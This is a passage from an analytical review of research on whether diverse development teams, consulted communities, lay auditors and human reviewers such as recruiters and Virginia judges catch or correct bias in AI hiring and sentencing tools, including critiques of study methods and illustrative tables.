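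A more recent experiment tested decisions that the Columbia researchers had made in advance. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 27 pairs of software engineering students to plan an AI system for approving loans. Each pair spent about an hour discussing 24 short descriptions of possible features and gave each a priority from 1 to 4. Magalhães and colleagues had classified the features as fair, unfair or neutral, but did not tell the students.

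In 13 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQ. Both kinds of pair generally favoured fair features and rejected unfair ones, but the pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected unfair features more consistently and made fewer mistakes about fairness. They talked more about inclusion and discrimination, while the other pairs focused more on practical goals.

This is weak evidence that background affects which features a team accepts. The researchers paired students at random, so friends could not choose each other, and then collected data on gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and socioeconomic background. They compared pairs by sexual orientation because that produced groups of similar size. With 13 pairs in one group and 14 in the other, a difference in average scores has a margin of error of about 0.8 standard deviations, so chance could produce quite a large gap.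 Students could skip the question about orientation, so some pairs may be in the wrong group.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of working with someone different, because a pair of two LGBTQ students counted as diverse. If LGBTQ students are individually better at spotting unfair features, the same result would appear even if mixing students had no effect. A company might not care which explanation is right, since adding an LGBTQ team member would help either way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare mixed pairs with pairs in which both students were LGBTQ and pairs in which neither was.

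No pair built a model, so the experiment cannot show whether a better list of features would have led to fairer loans.

### What developers report about their own teams

In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 professionals on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects involved sign language translation, models for an oil and gas company, language models in education and facial recognition for a cosmetics company, but not hiring or sentencing.

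The researchers grouped the answers into six roles that diversity played:

- bringing different perspectives that help identify bias
- encouraging empathy with the people a system affects
- drawing attention to systemic discrimination
- making decisions more inclusive and fair
- combining different kinds of expertise on complex problems
- acting as a safeguard against bias.

The most useful answers describe particular events. One participant recalled that having a deaf colleague led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product, instead of treating accessibility as a side issue. Two others said that teams with both men and women had uncovered assumptions based on men's experience. These accounts show how a team member's knowledge can change a design, and they point to decisions that researchers could test in an experiment.

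The participants' accounts cannot show how often diversity helps teams find bias or whether the final models were less biased, because the study did not measure the models or compare the teams with uniform ones. Its research question also asked what role diversity plays in finding bias, which assumes that it plays one. People who value diversity may remember the times it helped more readily than the times it made no difference. The participants included 16 men, 8 women and one non-binary person, but only one of the participants was Black, so the study offers little evidence about what Black developers contribute.

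The account of the interviews is also inconsistent. De Souza Santos and colleagues report interviews of 23 to 42 minutes but only 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings. Excluding the three people who answered by questionnaire, the remaining 22 interviews would take more than 8 hours even at 23 minutes each.

### Whether a team uses what its members say

Diversity on a team may make little difference if colleagues dismiss what some members say. In experiments that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite, mixed groups were more likely to find the right answer but felt less comfortable and less certain. A manager who judged the teams by how smoothly they worked might prefer the uniform group, even though it made more mistakes. Mixed groups may also take longer to agree. The delay helps if it gives them time to find a bad label, but it is a problem if the team has a deadline.

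Over time, discomfort may affect who stays and whose ideas count. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite an analysis of three decades of US doctoral dissertations, which found that students from underrepresented groups produced more novel work but got less credit for it in their academic careers.

Something similar may happen in software engineering. *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2025) found that in 60,000 mock interviews, interviewers rated the quality of women's code 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, which would put the average woman's rating at about the 45th percentile of men's. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for an objective measure of code quality, and showing interviewers automated performance measures did not reduce it. But there was no gap when evaluators judged the code without live interaction, even if they knew the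 programmer's gender. The study did not test whether colleagues also discount a woman's warning about the data, but they may if they discount women's work in the same way during meetings. A written review might be a fairer way to raise such concerns.

Research on teams in general gives no reason to expect diversity to bring a large, automatic benefit. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that the overall effect of diversity on team performance ranges from positive to slightly negative across reviews that combine many studies. The effect tends to be more positive when members are open to differences, power is more equal and leaders support inclusion. Most of this research measured outcomes such as the quality of ideas or solutions, not whether a model was biased.

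### Separating diversity from mandate and resources

Even a study of real models could overstate the effect of diversity, because companies that hire diverse teams may also require and pay for fairness tests. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* assigned people to teams at random, which real companies do not do.

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, half require fairness tests. Requiring the tests cuts the share of companies with biased models from 60% to 20%, and the make-up of the development team has no effect.

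| | Diverse teams | Uniform teams |
|---|---|---|
| Tests required | 8 of 40 models biased | 2 of 10 models biased |
| Tests not required | 6 of 10 models biased | 24 of 40 models biased |
| All companies | 14 of 50 (28%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that diverse teams build biased models about half as often as other teams. Comparing companies with the same policy would remove the difference.

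*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), another interview study, lists a homogeneous team as a warning sign of bias, but one participant emphasised policy. The participant said that missing fields for social identification in forms can easily go unnoticed if the company has no policy on diversity in software. A company could adopt such a policy, or consult the people its system affects, without changing who is on the development team.

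Policy and diversity may also reinforce each other. A testing requirement works better if someone on the team knows which groups to test, and that knowledge is of little use without the time and authority to run the tests. Researchers could measure both effects by randomly forming mixed and uniform teams, then giving a random half of each kind a testing budget and the authority to choose the label. They would compare the finished models on a representative sample of people whose true outcomes are known. With enough teams, this would show whether diversity helps by itself, only when a team has that budget and authority, or not at all.

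## Whether users and affected groups catch or correct the bias

People outside the development team can also find or correct a model's bias. While designing a system, developers may consult the people it will affect. Members of the public may test it before or after its release. Judges, probation officers and recruiters act on its output, and many can overrule it. However, a job applicant may spot a fault but be unable to correct it, and a judge can overrule a score without knowing what is wrong with it.

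### Consulting people during design

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) traces participatory design to the 1970s, when Scandinavian workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. The developers of a risk tool could similarly learn from the people it scores. Someone who has been on parole may know that people in his area miss appointments because the buses are unreliable, so a record of missed appointments partly reflects poor bus service.

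Such knowledge can change a model only if developers leave the relevant decisions open. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and recorded what participants could influence.

| What happened in the project | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its features or cut-offs | 8 |
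| Participants could decide against using AI at all | 0 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |

A job applicant who helps design the screen that explains a rejection does not influence the label or the training data, so the model will reject the same people as before. The review counted what participants could influence but did not measure whether the finished models were less biased.

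Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had worked on participatory projects, but none had worked on a hiring or sentencing tool. The closest was a social welfare researcher who had to deal with courts, judges and attorneys. That work also affected children, who had no say because the law does not let them make such decisions. Several interviewees said that deadlines and funding had forced them to scale back their plans. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was still better than nothing. Another admitted that the team had started with the people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit.

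In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They had earlier interviewed job seekers, recruiters and company representatives about fairness, and they used the answers to choose a measure of gender bias. The measure compares how often the system picks qualified women and qualified men, instead of all the women and men in the database. The interviews influenced how the researchers tested the system, but not how it ranked people.

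Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people to make a product look legitimate but gives them no real influence. They also point out that people already contribute to AI without pay, and often without knowing it, when they solve an image puzzle to log in to a website or correct a system's mistakes. They recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who take part. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when large American companies used participatory design to improve office technology. The products got better, but the people who helped design them did not necessarily benefit.

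Even a good consultation may not help people elsewhere. Companies want to sell the same product in many places, and Sloane and colleagues argue that early participation becomes less valuable as a product spreads. If a vendor designs a screening tool with nurses in one state and then sells it to warehouses in another, the warehouse workers have had no say in it. This resembles distribution shift, except that the vendor's knowledge of what people need, as well as its data, comes from a different setting.

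### Whether people notice skewed data

People can object to unrepresentative training data only if they notice it. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments by Chen, Jang and Sundar with 769 participants in total. The researchers built 12 versions of a prototype meant to recognise emotions from faces. They showed participants examples of its training images and asked whether the system treated every racial group equally.

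In some versions of the training data, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black, so a model could learn to use race as a sign of emotion. In others, all the faces were white, a simple case of representation bias. Most participants noticed no bias in any of the three experiments.

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. The Black participants were more likely to notice bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. This is direct evidence that members of a disadvantaged group can see a fault that others miss, but it also suggests that they may notice an insulting pattern more easily than an absence. No single picture in an all-white set is obviously wrong, and neither is any single résumé in a file of résumés from men.

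People noticed bias when they saw the system make more mistakes with Black faces, but they judged it by those mistakes and ignored the training data. They could recognize the mistakes because anyone can see that a smiling person is not sad. Such evidence is largely missing in hiring and sentencing, where nobody observes the outcomes of rejected applicants or jailed defendants.

Visible diversity can also make people less suspicious of an AI system. In an experiment with 597 participants, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, made users expect a fairer system and trust it more. That trust would be misplaced if, for example, the labellers were a racially diverse group of recruiters who had all given women lower ratings.

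### Audits by ordinary users

Experts usually test a system for the faults they think of. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes IndieLabel, a tool built so that people without technical training could test for other faults. The researchers tried it on Perspective API, software that rates how toxic online comments are.

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how a user audits Perspective with IndieLabel. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. IndieLabel compares these ratings with those of the people who labelled Perspective's training data, and predicts how the user would rate thousands of other comments. The user then picks a topic, looks at the comments where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings, and writes a report for the developers. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

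The 17 participants found faults that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The participants drew on their own experience and that of their communities, which supports the idea that diverse users find different faults. The study had only 17 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much diversity added. Participants also disagreed about some topics, such as when a slur for people with intellectual disabilities is acceptable, and the developers still have to choose in those cases.

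Stanford HAI reports that the method could be adapted to a company's model for rating job applicants. Users could rate 20 applications and compare their ratings with the model's. However, a user's view of an applicant is only weak evidence of how well he would do the job, whereas her view that a comment insults her group is itself evidence that the comment is toxic. The audit would be better at finding features that the model misreads, such as a career break or a foreign qualification.

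Users have also organised their own audits. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes how Twitter users found racial bias in the site's photo cropping, and reports that some such audits led companies to change or drop an algorithm. Twitter users could post as many photographs as they liked and compare the results, but a job applicant usually gets a single rejection without reasons, and a defendant gets a single score. Even Derek Mobley, whose lawsuit describes more than 100 rejections, could not see how Workday's tools had scored him or anyone else.

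### Who lay auditors overlook

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested whether members of the public can tell whom a government system might harm. Each of the 110 participants read up to three of 13 short descriptions of AI systems used in areas such as housing, immigration and education. They rated how risky a mistake would be and named the groups that might suffer. The researchers had made their own list of groups for each system.

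81.5% of participants named at least one group on the researchers' list, but on average they named only about half of the groups. They rarely overlooked race, but they named gender in only 50% of the cases where the researchers had listed it, and age in 43%. A public audit of hiring software could therefore miss older applicants, as New York's official audits do.

Participants named sexual orientation and gender identity, which the researchers had left off their list for all 13 systems. The researchers counted these answers as errors, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may show a broader social sensitivity.

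Participants' gender, age, income, education and minority status did not predict how risky they thought a system was. Jackson and colleagues conclude that public audits should concentrate on good discussion instead of recruiting a demographic cross-section. The evidence for this is limited. Only 37 of the 130 original respondents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority and 35 were LGBTQ, so the study could have missed moderate differences. The demographic comparison also covered only the risk ratings. It did not test whether older participants were more likely to name age, or gay participants to name sexual orientation, which is more relevant to catching bias.

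All the participants had watched a video about AI bias and passed a short test on it. They also saw a worked example in which a fictional social worker assessed a hiring system. People without this preparation would probably do worse.

### Reviewers who follow a biased ranking

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, which would protect applicants if that person corrected the software's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 online workers, most of whom were not professional recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were from one other racial group, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to favour one race by two to one.

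Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations from a simulated AI. The "mostly white" recommendations below copied the average bias of three real language models, and the "mostly non-white" ones reversed it. The table shows how often participants picked both white candidates, based on 1,526 choices across 16 jobs.

| Candidates the AI recommended | Picked both white candidates, high-paid jobs | Picked both white candidates, low-paid jobs |
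|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| White and non-white equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white | 75% | 70% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference without biased advice, but they reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly when its advice was moderately biased. They departed from it significantly only when the bias was extreme, and even then the difference was small.

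By these percentages, when most of the recommended candidates for high-paid jobs were white, participants picked an average of 1.75 of the two white candidates and 1.25 of the two others, or selection rates of 88% and 63%. The impact ratio is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. Without recommendations, the ratio was about 1.

Scepticism about the AI gave only partial protection. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant barely changed their choices when an extremely biased AI followed the usual stereotype, recommending white men for high-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones. When it reversed the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49 percentage points on average. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices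 about 13 points less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

A reviewer who sees one list at a time is unlikely to spot a moderate bias. If the AI recommends one white and one Black candidate for one job and two white candidates for the next, each list could be reasonable. The pattern becomes clear only over dozens of jobs, but each participant saw four.

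The main analysis did not include participants' race. About 112 of the 528 participants were Black, 38 Hispanic and 26 Asian, so the data could have supported at least a rough estimate for Black reviewers. The experiment shows that people follow biased advice, but not whether a more diverse group of reviewers would follow it less.

### Recruiters who can search for themselves

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result among professionals. Their data cover 58,765 jobs that Jobindex's recruiters worked on between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the software recommended candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could consult the recommendations and then search for other candidates, or skip them and search by hand. Names, photographs, birth dates and gender were hidden throughout.

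The software's own lists had the largest gender imbalance, and recruiters who searched by hand produced fairer ones. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first reviewed the recommendations and then searched for more candidates. Since these recruiters couldn't see anyone's gender, they probably weren't correcting the imbalance on purpose, and looking beyond the software's first choices may have been enough to reduce it.

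The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so some of the difference may come from the jobs. But the contrast with Wilson's experiment is plausible, because Wilson's participants had four minutes and could choose only from five people, while Jobindex's recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per job and could search for other candidates.

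Human choice can also undo a correction. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which people chose from lists that contained equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but not in those where the people choosing had strong preferences.

### Virginia's judges

The best evidence from sentencing concerns Virginia's risk score for drug, larceny and fraud offences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the state introduced it in 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets used to calculate the score. If the defendant scores below the cut-off, a ticked box on the cover page recommends an alternative to prison or jail. Judges can ignore this recommendation. Many cases end in plea deals, so prosecutors partly made some of the choices attributed here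 to judges.

Judges diverted only 44% of the defendants whom the tool recommended for diversion, and 16% of those it did not. The score still affected sentencing. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But the overall incarceration rate for these offences did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

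Judges departed from the score systematically. Among defendants with the same score and sentencing guideline, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23 than older ones. They were also more lenient to women and unemployed people. Among defendants above the cut-off, they were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's effect on the gap between younger and older defendants by measuring how that gap changed for offences the tool covered, then subtracting the change for offences it did not cover. They did the same for race.

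| Group compared | Estimated change in the gap in incarceration | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23, relative to older defendants | +4 points | +15 points |
| Black, relative to white, all judges | No detectable change | +3.7 points, but not robust |
| Black, relative to white, judges who responded most to the score | +4 points, borderline significance | Not estimated |

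Judges' discretion therefore protected young people from most of the tool's effect. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Judges were probably following that tradition rather than correcting an error in the score, since young people do reoffend more often. A separate risk score that Stevenson and Doleac built did not predict when judges would depart from the official one, so there is no sign that judges were using better information about risk.

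For race, judges' discretion had the opposite effect. Among the half of judges who responded most to the score, sentences for Black defendants grew by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges made more exceptions for white defendants with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac advise caution because their measure of responsiveness is imprecise and these judges may differ from others. The statewide result is also uncertain, since it can't rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences.

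In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that the study predicted a small increase in reoffending. Whether judges should have followed the tool more closely therefore depends on how a court weighs these results.

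Many judges knew little about the score they were overruling. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who does not know how much age affects the score may take a young defendant's high score as a sign of bad character. The tool also gave only a ranking, not a probability of reoffending.

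*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges deciding on pretrial release, in which some used their discretion to make better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The less successful judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of misbehavior before trial. The more successful judges may have been better at identifying which additional facts mattered.

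### Diversity, information and the power to overrule

No study of sentencing or hiring seems to have varied the diversity of a tool's users and measured whether outcomes became fairer. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust link between judges' experience, severity or past racial disparities and how closely they followed the score, but the analysis did not cover judges' own race, gender or age. The evidence that users' backgrounds matter comes from emotion recognition and online comments, and it concerns noticing bias, which is only the first step towards correcting it.

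A hypothetical employer's software produces 100 biased shortlists, and each goes to one reviewer. Reviewers from the disadvantaged group notice the bias in 30% of the lists they see, and other reviewers notice it in 10%.

| What reviewers can do | Lists corrected, no reviewers from the group | Lists corrected, half from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Report a problem to a manager, who acts on one report in ten | 1 | 2 |
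| Change the list themselves | 10 | 20 |
| Change the list, and see the software's past selection rates for each group, so that everyone notices 80% of biased lists | 80 | 80 |

Diversity doubles the number of corrections in the first two rows, but when reviewers have no power, that is only one more corrected list. It makes no difference in the last row, because the figures show all reviewers what only some would otherwise have noticed. Real reviewers might ignore the figures, which also would not help with groups that the employer does not record, such as gay applicants. For those groups, reviewers may have only their own knowledge to alert them to bias.

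Letting judges depart from the score without showing them the pattern in their decisions can also do harm, as the exceptions for white defendants in Virginia suggest. Like the recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time, a judge who sentences one person at a time can't easily see such a pattern alone. A court could regularly give judges a summary of their own departures from the score, broken down by defendants' race and age.
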